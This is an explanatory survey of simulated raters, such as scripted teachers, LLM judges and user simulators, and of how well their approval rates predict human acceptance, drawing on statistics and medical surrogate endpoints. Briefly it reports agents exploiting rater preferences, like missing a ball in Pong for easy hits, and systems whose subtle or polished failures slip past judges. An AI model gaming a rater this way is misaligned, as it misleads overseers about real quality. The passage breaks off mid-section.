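# Simulated raters as predictors of human acceptance of AI behaviour

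## What a simulated rater is and what its approval rate measures

A simulated rater is an automatic stand-in for a person who judges what an AI system has done. It may be a short program, or a language model that grades finished work or plays the customer in a conversation. Developers run it on many samples of a system's behaviour, and its approval rate is the share of samples it approves. They often use this rate to predict human acceptance, meaning how often real people would approve, keep or go on using the same work.

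*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how a person and OpenAI's model GPT-4o played the same customer, who wants to return an air purifier. Each dealt with a customer-service agent, a language model that talks with customers and can change the company's records. GPT-4o gave a name and ZIP code when asked, mentioned that it did not remember the order number, confirmed the return, asked for the refund through PayPal and thanked the agent. The person typed just a name and ZIP code, got an authentication error, had to enter the details again, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. If both conversations ended in a refund, the simulated customer would approve, having had no trouble, but the real one may still give the agent a poor rating or telephone next time.

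Developers accept this risk because human ratings are slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly. A system that learns by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged it prohibitively expensive to have people score all of it directly. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, point out that even the same participant behaves differently the second time, having learned from the first, so a study with real users cannot be a fixed benchmark for future systems. A simulator can be rerun unchanged on each new system. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that automatic tests can run on thousands of tasks at every code change without exposing customers to the agent's mistakes, but it warns that they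 can create false confidence if they don't match how people really use the product.

### Preference learning and the scripted teacher

The simplest simulated rater comes from preference learning, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour and the system learns from many such choices instead of from a scoring rule written by an engineer. The method suits tasks that people cannot easily specify but can recognise when done well, such as Christiano and colleagues' example of a robot scrambling an egg.

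A reward model is a neural network that developers fit to those choices. It scores each piece of behaviour, with higher scores for the kind people tend to pick, and developers then train the system to score higher. A few hundred or a few thousand human choices can therefore guide far more training than anyone could watch.

The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If behaviours A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

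$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

When two behaviours have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being preferred, and a behaviour with a lead of one point has a chance of about 73 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten points to every behaviour's reward doesn't change them. A reward model based only on comparisons therefore has no natural zero and no threshold above which people would find a behaviour acceptable.

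A scripted teacher is a program that replaces the human rater. It scores two clips of behaviour with a known reward function, usually the task's own score, and picks the clip with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues compared such a "synthetic oracle" with their human contractors. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built on scripted teachers, which can also declare a tie, or discard a pair when neither clip earns enough reward to be worth judging.

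Without injected errors, the scripted teacher is an idealised rater: it applies the target reward function exactly, without mistakes, fatigue or any change in standard. Lee and colleagues call it unrealistic to test only against such a teacher, and their program has settings for accidental mistakes, noisy choices and too much weight on the last moments of a clip. These settings make the teacher more realistic, but a programmer still chooses the errors, and they are still deviations from a fixed reward function, whereas a person comparing two robot gaits has no such function to consult.

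### Language models as judges and as users

Nobody has written a reward function for good advice or a clear essay, so for such open-ended work developers use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade finished outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the main arrangements early on. The judge may compare two answers to a question and pick the better one or call a tie, or it may score a single answer. Developers can also give the judge a reference solution where one exists, for instance in mathematics.

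The prompt sets the standard that a simulated rater applies, so a developer who edits a sentence of it may change the approval rate without changing the system under test. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), each judge model must reply with one letter, A or B. Under the standard rubric, the judge chooses the better or correct response. Under the strict rubric, any material factual error or material failure to follow the instructions is grounds for rejecting a response. This arrangement idealises the reader, because the judge receives the entire output, has no other work waiting, and is not affected by the answer afterwards. At temperature zero, the setting in that experiment, the model gives its most probable reply each time, so asking it again gives the researcher almost no new information, whereas a person's second opinion can be informative.

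A user simulator also takes part in the conversation. Balog and Zhai define the general problem as building an agent that can simulate every action a given user may take while trying to complete a given task on a given system. A language-model simulator takes a description of the user and the goal, along with the conversation so far, and generates the user's next message. Zhou and colleagues distinguish generating the user's turns from evaluating the agent, since the same simulator may do both.

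Simulated-user designs differ considerably in where the verdict comes from, and a reader can't tell which design is meant from the term "simulated users" in an abstract. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer ends the conversation without judging it, and a check on the company's database determines whether the agent succeeded. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, the simulated user reviews and approves the work. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulators rate the assistant after every turn, and the average of these ratings stands in for one person's rating of the whole conversation.

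These designs mostly idealise the user's knowledge. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), which concerns coding agents that ask about unclear requirements, gives its simulator a detailed requirements document that people have already validated. Few real clients have such a document. The prompt in *SWE-INTERACT* lets the simulator inspect the code privately before approving anything, whereas a customer who cannot read code has to approve it on trust. Both designs also include some realistic user behaviour. The *SWE-INTERACT* simulator is instructed to answer "not sure, your call" where the task leaves a detail open, and *Don't Guess, Just Ask* bases its personas on real interaction data. Still, one of those personas, the "Expert Nitpicker", gives accurate and detailed replies and keeps its goals stable, which makes it a better client than most agents will have.

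An automated grader is a fixed rule or test suite that passes or fails an output and, unlike all of the above, does not imitate a person. In Anthropic's example of a refund to a frustrated customer, the fixed checks require that the ticket is marked "resolved", the refund has gone through, and the agent has verified the customer's identity. A separate LLM judge reads the transcript for empathy and a clear explanation. The fixed checks idealise the goal, because they rely on someone being able to define a good result in advance.

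That assumption can fail in both directions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing their database check may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent might issue a return that the customer never confirmed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the opposite problem with tests from open-source projects. Programmers wrote many of these tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works.

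### What counts as human acceptance

Human acceptance is also measured in different ways. The easiest measure to collect is a stated rating. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate the agent's overall performance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). They also asked whether participants would like to use the agent again if they met similar problems in life. That decision is hypothetical, and a wrong answer has no consequences for the participant.

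A hypothetical decision can be much closer to a real one than a survey answer is. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR recruited maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They reviewed AI-written patches on the code-hosting site GitHub and accepted them or requested changes, much as they normally would. But the decisions were still hypothetical, because the patches were in private copies of the projects and no user would ever run them.

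Acceptance in actual use is a decision with consequences, such as a maintainer merging a patch into the live project or a customer returning to the same agent with the next problem. This is the form of acceptance that businesses care about and logs record, but it depends on circumstances as well as judgement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, reviews earlier research on GitHub in which an author's standing with the maintainers affected whether they merged the code. Contributors in that research also often blamed abandoned patches on maintainers not responding. A log would record such a patch as unaccepted, even though nobody may have judged it.

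Another kind of verdict is the one the person would still endorse after careful inspection. Suppose the customer with the air purifier ends the chat satisfied, but a week later sees on a bank statement that the agent refunded only the delivery charge, not the price of the purifier. The customer would no longer endorse the outcome they accepted while using the agent. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws a similar distinction between revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, and informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and informed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a link although the click neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

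How well a simulated rater appears to predict human acceptance depends on whether it is scored against use or endorsement. A strict LLM judge that rejects sloppy patches will look like a poor predictor of what hurried maintainers merge, but it may look like a good predictor of the same maintainers' verdicts after an hour's careful reading. A lenient simulated customer could show the reverse pattern. METR made part of this comparison possible by sending maintainers some human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, so each of those patches has both a past decision in use and a fresh review. Even a fresh review may not be the most careful one the reviewer could give, and no study can observe endorsement directly. Researchers approximate it by giving reviewers more time and better information, or by using expert reviewers.

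### Four things an approval rate might predict

Suppose a simulated rater approves 80 percent of what agent A does and 70 percent of what agent B does. The weakest claim a developer can draw is that people will also prefer A. That claim holds if people approve 55 percent of A's work and 50 percent of B's. Balog and Zhai note that such a relative comparison is less demanding for a simulator than measuring a system's actual usefulness. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, makes this kind of comparison between its LLM judge and human experts using pairwise accuracy, the proportion of model pairs that the judge and the experts rank in the same order. A team that has to ship one of two versions at the same price may need only this ranking.

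If A costs twice as much to run, the size of the difference starts to matter. The difference is ten points with the simulated rater and five with people, and A may be worth the extra cost at ten points but not at five.

The acceptance rate itself is harder still to predict. A simulated rater may report approval rates of 80% and 70% where people's would be 60% and 50%, which gets the difference right but both rates wrong by 20 points. Anyone deciding whether to release an agent at all needs the rates. Pairwise verdicts cannot show them, however many a developer collects, because the better of two answers may still be one that nobody would accept. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on marking students' mathematics, accordingly treats scoring one answer at a time as particularly important when an application needs calibrated absolute judgements.

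The strongest claim is that a simulated rater predicts a person's verdict on each individual item, such as a particular refund or patch. Equal approval rates do not establish this. A simulated rater and a person can each approve 60 of the same 100 refunds and agree on only 20, with each approving 40 that the other rejects. That may not matter for a report on average quality, but it matters a great deal if the company uses the simulated rater to decide which refunds an employee should review before the money goes out.

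The ordering from weak to strong is exact only for a perfect predictor. A rater that matched people on every item would also get the rates, the difference and the ranking right, but imperfect agreement guarantees much less. Suppose people approve 50 of agent A's 100 refunds and 55 of agent B's 100, and a simulated rater disagrees with them on ten refunds from each agent. If the rater approves ten of A's refunds that people rejected, while for B it approves five that people rejected and rejects five that people approved, its totals are 60 approvals for A and 55 for B. It agrees with people on 90 percent of the refunds but ranks the agents in the wrong order.

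## What statistical theory predicts when raters err, disagree or change

A simulated rater can be wrong about a refund or a patch in two ways: it can reject work that people accept, or approve work that people reject. Its sensitivity, Se, is the fraction it approves of the work people accept. Its specificity, Sp, is the fraction it rejects of the work people reject. If people accept a share p of a system's work, the simulated rater's approval rate is

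$$a = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

The first term is the acceptable work that the rater approves, and the second is the unacceptable work that it lets through. Researchers estimate Se and Sp by running the rater on a sample with known answers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified pairs of review comments as similar or dissimilar. It was right on 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity 0.97.

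### When the simulated rater makes mistakes

Take a weaker rater, with Se of 0.9 and Sp of 0.7, and two systems whose work people accept 60 and 70 percent of the time. The first gets an approval rate of 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.66, and the second gets 0.72. The rater puts the systems in the right order, but the ten-point difference has shrunk to six. Rearranging the formula explains the shrinkage:

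$$a = (Se + Sp - 1)\,p + (1 - Sp)$$

The measured difference between any two systems is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.6 here. If Se and Sp add up to 1, the rater approves good and bad work equally often, so the measured difference is always zero.

The rates themselves are also wrong, by six points for the first system and two for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of a judge with the same two error rates, which overstates any true rate below 75 percent and understates any above it. A developer who knows Se and Sp can solve the formula for p, but one who uses the approval rate uncorrected may be badly misled. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the defects. Even if such a judge never rejected good work,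 it would approve 90 percent of a system's work when people accepted only half. On one batch the judge reported no defects, which gives almost no information about how many there were.

The correct ranking in the first example depends on Se and Sp being the same for both systems. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, calls this assumption by its statistical name, non-differential misclassification. Suppose people accept 55 percent of a third system's work, but its polished style makes failures harder to spot and lowers the rater's specificity on its work to 0.5. Its approval rate is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.72, which is higher than the rate for the system that people accept 60 percent of the time and equal to the rate for the one they accept 70 percent of the time.

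Specificity can also fall when a developer fixes only the visible part of a problem. Suppose half of the 60-percent system's failures are obvious and half are subtle, and the rater catches 90 percent of the obvious ones and 50 percent of the subtle ones, which averages to the original specificity of 0.7. If an update turns every obvious failure into a subtle one, specificity falls to 0.5 and the approval rate rises from 66 to 74 percent, even though people still accept 60 percent of the work.

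When two versions are nearly equal, a much smaller change in the rater's accuracy is enough to reverse their ranking. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a new version that is truly two points better, at 65 percent. If the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version's outputs, the new version scores a quarter of a point lower than the old one. Running the judge on more tasks makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

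*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case from real data in which two LLM judges ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 12B was correct 4.8 percentage points more often than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Se + Sp − 1 for the two judges was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. The judges were assessed against correctness on a benchmark, which people's approval may not follow, but the result shows that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between two ordinary models.

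Even within one system, Se and Sp are averages over items, so the sample used to estimate them has to resemble the items the rater will judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from content moderation, where risky, widely seen posts are also harder to label. Error rates estimated from a convenient sample would then be wrong for the posts that matter most.

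### When people make random errors

The formula treats people's verdicts as the truth, but people also make mistakes. In the simplest model of rater noise, everyone has the same stable verdict on an item, meaning the answer they would give most often if asked many times, and each time a person is asked, they give the opposite answer with probability 0.15.

A simulated rater that always gave the stable verdict would agree with a person's actual answer 85 percent of the time. Two people agree when both give the stable verdict or both slip, which happens 74.5 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). In this model, a simulated rater can therefore exceed the rate of agreement between two people, which researchers often use as the human ceiling.

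A simulated rater that reaches that ceiling, agreeing with people 74.5 percent of the time, as often as they agree with each other, still gets the stable verdict wrong on 15 percent of items. A majority of five people gets it wrong on only 3 percent, because people's slips differ from one person to the next.

Random slips by human raters pull the acceptance rate towards 50 percent, unless exactly half the work is acceptable. If people's stable verdict is favourable for 80 percent of items but they slip at random 15 percent of the time, they accept 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71 percent. A perfect rater, which always gives the stable verdict, accepts 80 percent. A company that requires 75 percent acceptance before release would therefore pass the system on the perfect rater's figure and fail it on the human one. Slips also shrink the differences between systems, so a ten-point gap with the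 perfect rater becomes seven points with people.

These results assume that people slip independently and equally often on every system's work. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticises models of human feedback for assuming constant noise, since a rater's energy and motivation may change during an interaction. If one system's answers are so long that people slip 30 percent of the time, its stable acceptance rate of 85 percent becomes an observed 64 percent. The system in the previous paragraph had a lower stable rate, 80 percent, but a higher observed rate, 71 percent. The perfect rater would then rank the two systems in the opposite order from the people who use them.

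For ratings on a scale, the corresponding result is the attenuation of correlation, which Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, traces to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. The underlying model, as *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* sets it out, treats each observed score as a stable part plus an independent error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part. If simulated and human scores have reliabilities $R_S$ and $R_H$, then

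$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}} \sqrt{R_S R_H}$$

If human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, a simulated rater that perfectly tracked the stable scores behind them would correlate with those ratings at only √0.6, or about 0.77. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) measured lower reliabilities, of 0.49 to 0.55, for individual human ratings.

A developer who observes a correlation of 0.54 can divide by 0.77 and estimate that the correlation with the stable scores is about 0.70. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, cautions that this correction does not improve a measure's predictive power. The correction helps show whether a low correlation comes from measurement error or from a real lack of relationship, but only if the errors in the two sets of scores are independent. If people and an LLM judge both overrate long answers,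 the shared error raises the correlation between their scores, and the correction raises it further.

Averaging many ratings makes scores more reliable, so correlations between averages tend to be higher. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges and people rated how guarded responses were. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 across single responses and at 0.78 across the averages for the 25 models. The higher figure is relevant to ranking models, and the lower one to filtering individual responses.

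### When people disagree for good

People may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 55 percent of customers accept every reply from a chatty service agent, 45 percent reject every reply, and no one would change their answer if asked again. Human acceptance is 55 percent, but a simulated rater that imitates the majority has an approval rate of 100 percent. If human acceptance then falls to 45 percent, the simulated rater's approval rate drops to zero.

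Suppose 55 percent of customers would accept each reply, and a simulated rater approves every reply. The rater agrees with a randomly chosen customer 55 percent of the time, which is the best possible score on the usual measure without information about the individual customer. But it puts the acceptance rate at 100 percent. A rater that approved each reply with probability 0.55 would report the correct acceptance rate but agree with a random customer only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5 percent of the time. Choosing the simulated rater with the best item-by-item agreement can therefore mean choosing the one with the worst estimate of the acceptance rate.

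The distortion is this large only because every reply splits customers in the same, nearly even proportions. If 90 percent of customers accept one third of the replies, 60 percent accept another third and 30 percent accept the rest, human acceptance averages 60 percent, and the majority rater accepts 67 percent. The calculation also assumes that the majority preference in the rater's training data or prompt matches that of the customers. If paid annotators prefer brisk replies, a rater that imitates them may reject everything that most customers like.

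When each reply gets only one verdict, stable disagreement between customers can't be distinguished from noise. An acceptance rate of 55 percent could come from two groups with firm opinions, or from customers who are all undecided and answer almost at random. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because those with firm opinions would repeat their answers.

More ratings per item reduce noise, but they don't resolve a lasting 55-45 split, so a developer has to decide whose acceptance counts or offer different groups different behaviour. Lee, Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling on one label. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, but for a service agent's tone, the label depends on the procedure. A majority vote, for example, treats behaviour that 55 percent of people accept as if everyone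 accepted it.

### When people's standards change

A simple model of a standard shift gives each piece of work a quality q and each rater a threshold t, and makes acceptance more likely the further quality exceeds the threshold:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q - t)}}$$

The probability of acceptance follows the Bradley-Terry curve, with a threshold in place of the second behaviour. When quality is one unit above the threshold, customers accept 73 percent of the work. Suppose they then try a better agent elsewhere and their threshold rises by half a unit. They now accept 62 percent, but a simulated rater whose model and prompt have not changed still predicts 73 percent.

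The developer cannot tell why the human rate fell from 73 to 62 percent. Quality may have dropped by half a unit, the threshold may have risen by half a unit, or quality may have risen by one unit and the threshold by one and a half. All three changes leave q − t at 0.5, so the predicted acceptance rate is the same. With more ratings of the new work, the developer could estimate the 62 percent more precisely but still could not tell which explanation is correct.

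The frozen rater supplies some of the missing information only if its own errors have stayed the same. If its figure stays at 73 percent while human acceptance falls, this suggests that people have become stricter, but the system may instead have got worse in a way the rater does not detect. Anchor items give better evidence. If people once accepted 73 percent of a set of old outputs and now accept 62 percent of them, their threshold has moved. This conclusion still assumes that they judge old and new outputs by the same threshold.

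A rising standard can also make progress look larger than it feels to users. If quality and the users' threshold both rise by half a unit, human acceptance stays at 73 percent while the frozen rater's predicted acceptance rate rises to 82 percent.

If every rater's threshold shifts by the same amount for all systems, the systems keep their order, but the gaps between their acceptance rates change. For example, if thresholds rise by half a unit, two systems accepted 95 and 73 percent of the time fall to 92 and 62 percent. The gap grows from 22 points to 30, although neither system has changed.

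A change in what people value can reverse the order too. Suppose agent A scores 2 for correctness and 0 for friendliness, and B scores 1 and 1.5. If users weight the two qualities equally, B leads by 2.5 to 2. If they later care half as much about friendliness, B's total drops to 1.75 and A leads, but a rater with the old weights still ranks B first.

Temporary changes do much less damage. If the threshold is half a unit too high for half of the ratings and half a unit too low for the rest, average acceptance falls only from 73 to 72 percent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the general argument with a Bradley-Terry model in which preferences depend on the rater's state, such as mood or attention. Independent shifts around a stable preference act like noise, but a persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging. They suggest,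 so far without data, that stressful annotation work might cause such a persistent shift.

A company may also stop collecting the human verdicts that would reveal a shift. Schultzberg considers a company that releases every change with a high enough simulated score and tests only the doubtful ones on users. If high scores gradually stop predicting user satisfaction, the results of the remaining tests can stay exactly the same. He recommends also testing a random fraction of the high-scoring changes on users.

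### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical statisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades. Because waiting for heart attacks or deaths may take years, trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, in place of the outcome that matters to patients. A drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. Encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, which doctors hoped would prevent sudden deaths. In a randomised trial, as Journal Watch reported, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

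A surrogate can predict the outcome well among patients on the same treatment, yet comparing treatments by the surrogate can still favour the worse one. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show this with a surrogate that correlates perfectly with the outcome within each treatment group. The line relating surrogate to outcome differs between the two groups, so the average surrogate can fall from one group to the other while the average outcome rises.

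The same thing can happen with an LLM judge that scores answers out of ten. Suppose its scores equal people's scores for system A but are two points too high for every answer from the wordier system B. Within each system, the judge ranks the answers in the same order as people do. But if the judge's averages are 6 for A and 7 for B, people's averages are 6 and 5, so the judge rates B higher while people rate A higher. A validation study that reports only the correlation for each system would not reveal the error.

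*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict criterion that excludes this case. Among patients with the same surrogate history, the rate of the true outcome must not depend on the treatment. For a simulated rater, this means that among outputs with the same verdict, the rate of human acceptance must not depend on which system produced them. If that holds, and people accept outputs the rater approves more often than those it rejects, a system with a higher approval rate also has higher human acceptance.

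The polished system from the earlier example violates the criterion, because people accept only 69 percent of its approved outputs, compared with 82 percent of those from the 60-percent system. The first pair of systems also violates it, with acceptance rates of 82 and 88 percent for approved outputs, even though the rater ranked that pair correctly. Meeting both the criterion and the condition on approved outputs is therefore enough for a correct ranking, but not necessary. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

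A surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the true outcome. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews work on the paradox since 2007, including a proof that it can occur even when surrogate and outcome are positively associated. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies the idea to LLM judges, which may score a version of an AI system higher for its longer, more elaborate answers even though users dislike it.

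They also tested whether the relationship between a cheap judge's scores and a better rater's scores, learned on one system, carried over to others. It held for three systems but overestimated the better rater's scores for a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on average. The better rater was OpenAI's GPT-5, so the experiment tests how well one simulated rater predicts another.

Similarly, in medicine, a surrogate that works for one treatment can fail for another. Baker and Kramer point out that statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of cardiovascular events, whereas hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen plus progestin lowers cholesterol but raises that rate. Finding that a judge predicts users' reactions to small changes in a prompt therefore gives a developer little reason to trust its predictions about a new model.

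The most direct evidence is a record of many past product changes that gives each one's effect on the simulated score and on the user outcome. Schultzberg calls the required relationship trial-level surrogacy, treating each product change like a clinical trial. He proves that it can hold when Prentice's criterion fails, and vice versa. Such a record has its own attenuation problem, because both effects are noisy estimates. In his main example, simulated effects truly explain 60 percent of the variation in user effects. With reliabilities of 0.8 for the simulated estimates and 0.5 for the user estimates, they appear to explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 24 percent.

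Mixing different kinds of change can cause the opposite error. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes. Within each group, simulated effects are unrelated to user effects, but in the combined data they explain 81 percent of the variation in user effects. This can happen if, for example, new models tend to raise both measures and wording edits raise neither. The combined figure would not help a developer choose between two wording edits.

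He also applied the method to 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. After he corrected for noise, differences in the ratings explained about 2 percent of the variation in click effects. Measurement noise cannot account for such a weak relationship, because the reliabilities were high, at 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. A judge asked to predict clicks rather than rate clarity might have done better.

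## Training experiments with simulated and human feedback

During training, a rater's verdicts affect what the system does next, so a small difference between two raters can grow from round to round. Researchers measure this effect by training the same learner twice, once on a simulated rater's choices and once on people's. The main comparisons date from 2017 to 2024 and use video games, simulated robots and language models that are far out of date, but papers from 2026 still use similar simulated raters.

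### Video games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the score. The agents learned from comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. Either contractors compared the clips, or a synthetic oracle picked the one that had earned more reward. The researchers measured every agent by the task's true score.

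On most of the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were as effective as somewhere between 350 and 700 oracle comparisons. The exception was the Ant robot, which learned considerably more from people than from the oracle. The contractors' instructions told them to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which rewarded an early step towards walking. The task's own reward contained a similar bonus, but it helped less.

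On most Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as the same number from the oracle, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer oracle comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, or worked at uneven speeds, which bunched their labels up in some stretches of training. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the oracle's. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

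The set-up also made it easier for people to match the oracle. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from the robotics rewards because viewers can't see torques in a video. Unlike a customer judging a service agent, the contractors also had written instructions that came close to stating the reward. For the one-legged Hopper, for example, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height as the tie-breaker.

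*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on nine games with a different learning algorithm, which started from recordings of an expert player. Human and simulated feedback gave similar results in most games. Human feedback gave better results only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

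Part of the explanation is that the raters wanted something other than a high score. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes gained by missing the ball and then getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this led it to repeat fruitless behaviour.

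Random mistakes explain less of the gap between human and simulated feedback. Ibarz and colleagues found that their contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10 percent of pairs. They then added random errors to the oracle's labels at various rates to measure what mistakes alone would do. Error rates of 5 to 10 percent had little effect in most games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

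Small differences between the human and oracle results in the 2017 experiments may be luck, because the human results come from a single training run per task, while the oracle's are averages of three or five runs. The difference also depends on the learner. The agent trained on human feedback failed at Qbert in 2017, but a year later, an agent that started from expert recordings did about as well at the game with human feedback as with the oracle's.

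### Scripted teachers with built-in mistakes

Other researchers tried to make the oracle behave more like a person. The B-Pref benchmark by Lee and colleagues does this with a short program that has five settings. For each pair of clips, the program first adds up the reward in each to get totals $R_A$ and $R_B$. If neither total reaches a minimum, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the pair, as a person might when both clips show a robot flailing on the floor. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie.

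Otherwise it chooses a clip at random, with better clips more likely to win:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A} + e^{\beta S_B}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. The rationality parameter $\beta$ controls how consistently the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity it becomes the oracle. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how short-sighted the teacher is. At $\gamma = 1$ every step counts equally. The benchmark uses 0.9, so each step counts 10 percent less than the one after it, and the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 percent of the weight. The teacher also reverses its choice with probability $\varepsilon$, to imitate someone pressing the wrong key.

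The teacher's errors under $\beta$ depend on how close the two clips' total rewards are, but its errors under $\varepsilon$ don't. With $\beta = 1$ and no other changes, the teacher picks the worse clip 27 percent of the time when the totals differ by one point, but less than 1 percent of the time when they differ by five. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a teacher that is otherwise an oracle is wrong 10 percent of the time, however obvious the answer is. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the task unchanged but makes the teacher more consistent.

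The thresholds for skipping and ties rise as the agent improves, because Lee and colleagues set them at 10 percent of the current agent's average reward per clip. If the agent earns 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 points per 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2.5. Once it earns 800 points, the threshold is 4, so the skipping teacher discards some clips it would previously have judged.

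Lee and colleagues trained two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, changing one setting at a time. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, skipping pairs or declaring ties led to better results than the oracle's perfect choices.

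Such tests can show which kinds of error a learning method tolerates, and whether one method tolerates them better than another. A method that fails when 10 percent of labels are wrong will probably have trouble with people too, since the contractors in the Atari experiments made nearly that many mistakes. But the errors are invented and Lee and colleagues tested no human raters, so a developer can't use their results to estimate how much performance a method would lose with real people. Because the reward function stays fixed, the program also can't imitate the Pong rater who preferred an easy hit to a point, so a method could pass every test and still fail with that rater.

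*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's random errors to make its scripted raters more like people, altering 16 percent of the labels in one condition and 28 percent in another. Unlike B-Pref, it gives each simulated user different weights for the qualities of a movement, which allows for lasting disagreement between users.

### Fifty people per pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested the standard oracle against a large crowd. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run as three separate tasks. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of feedback between steps 10,000 and 190,000.

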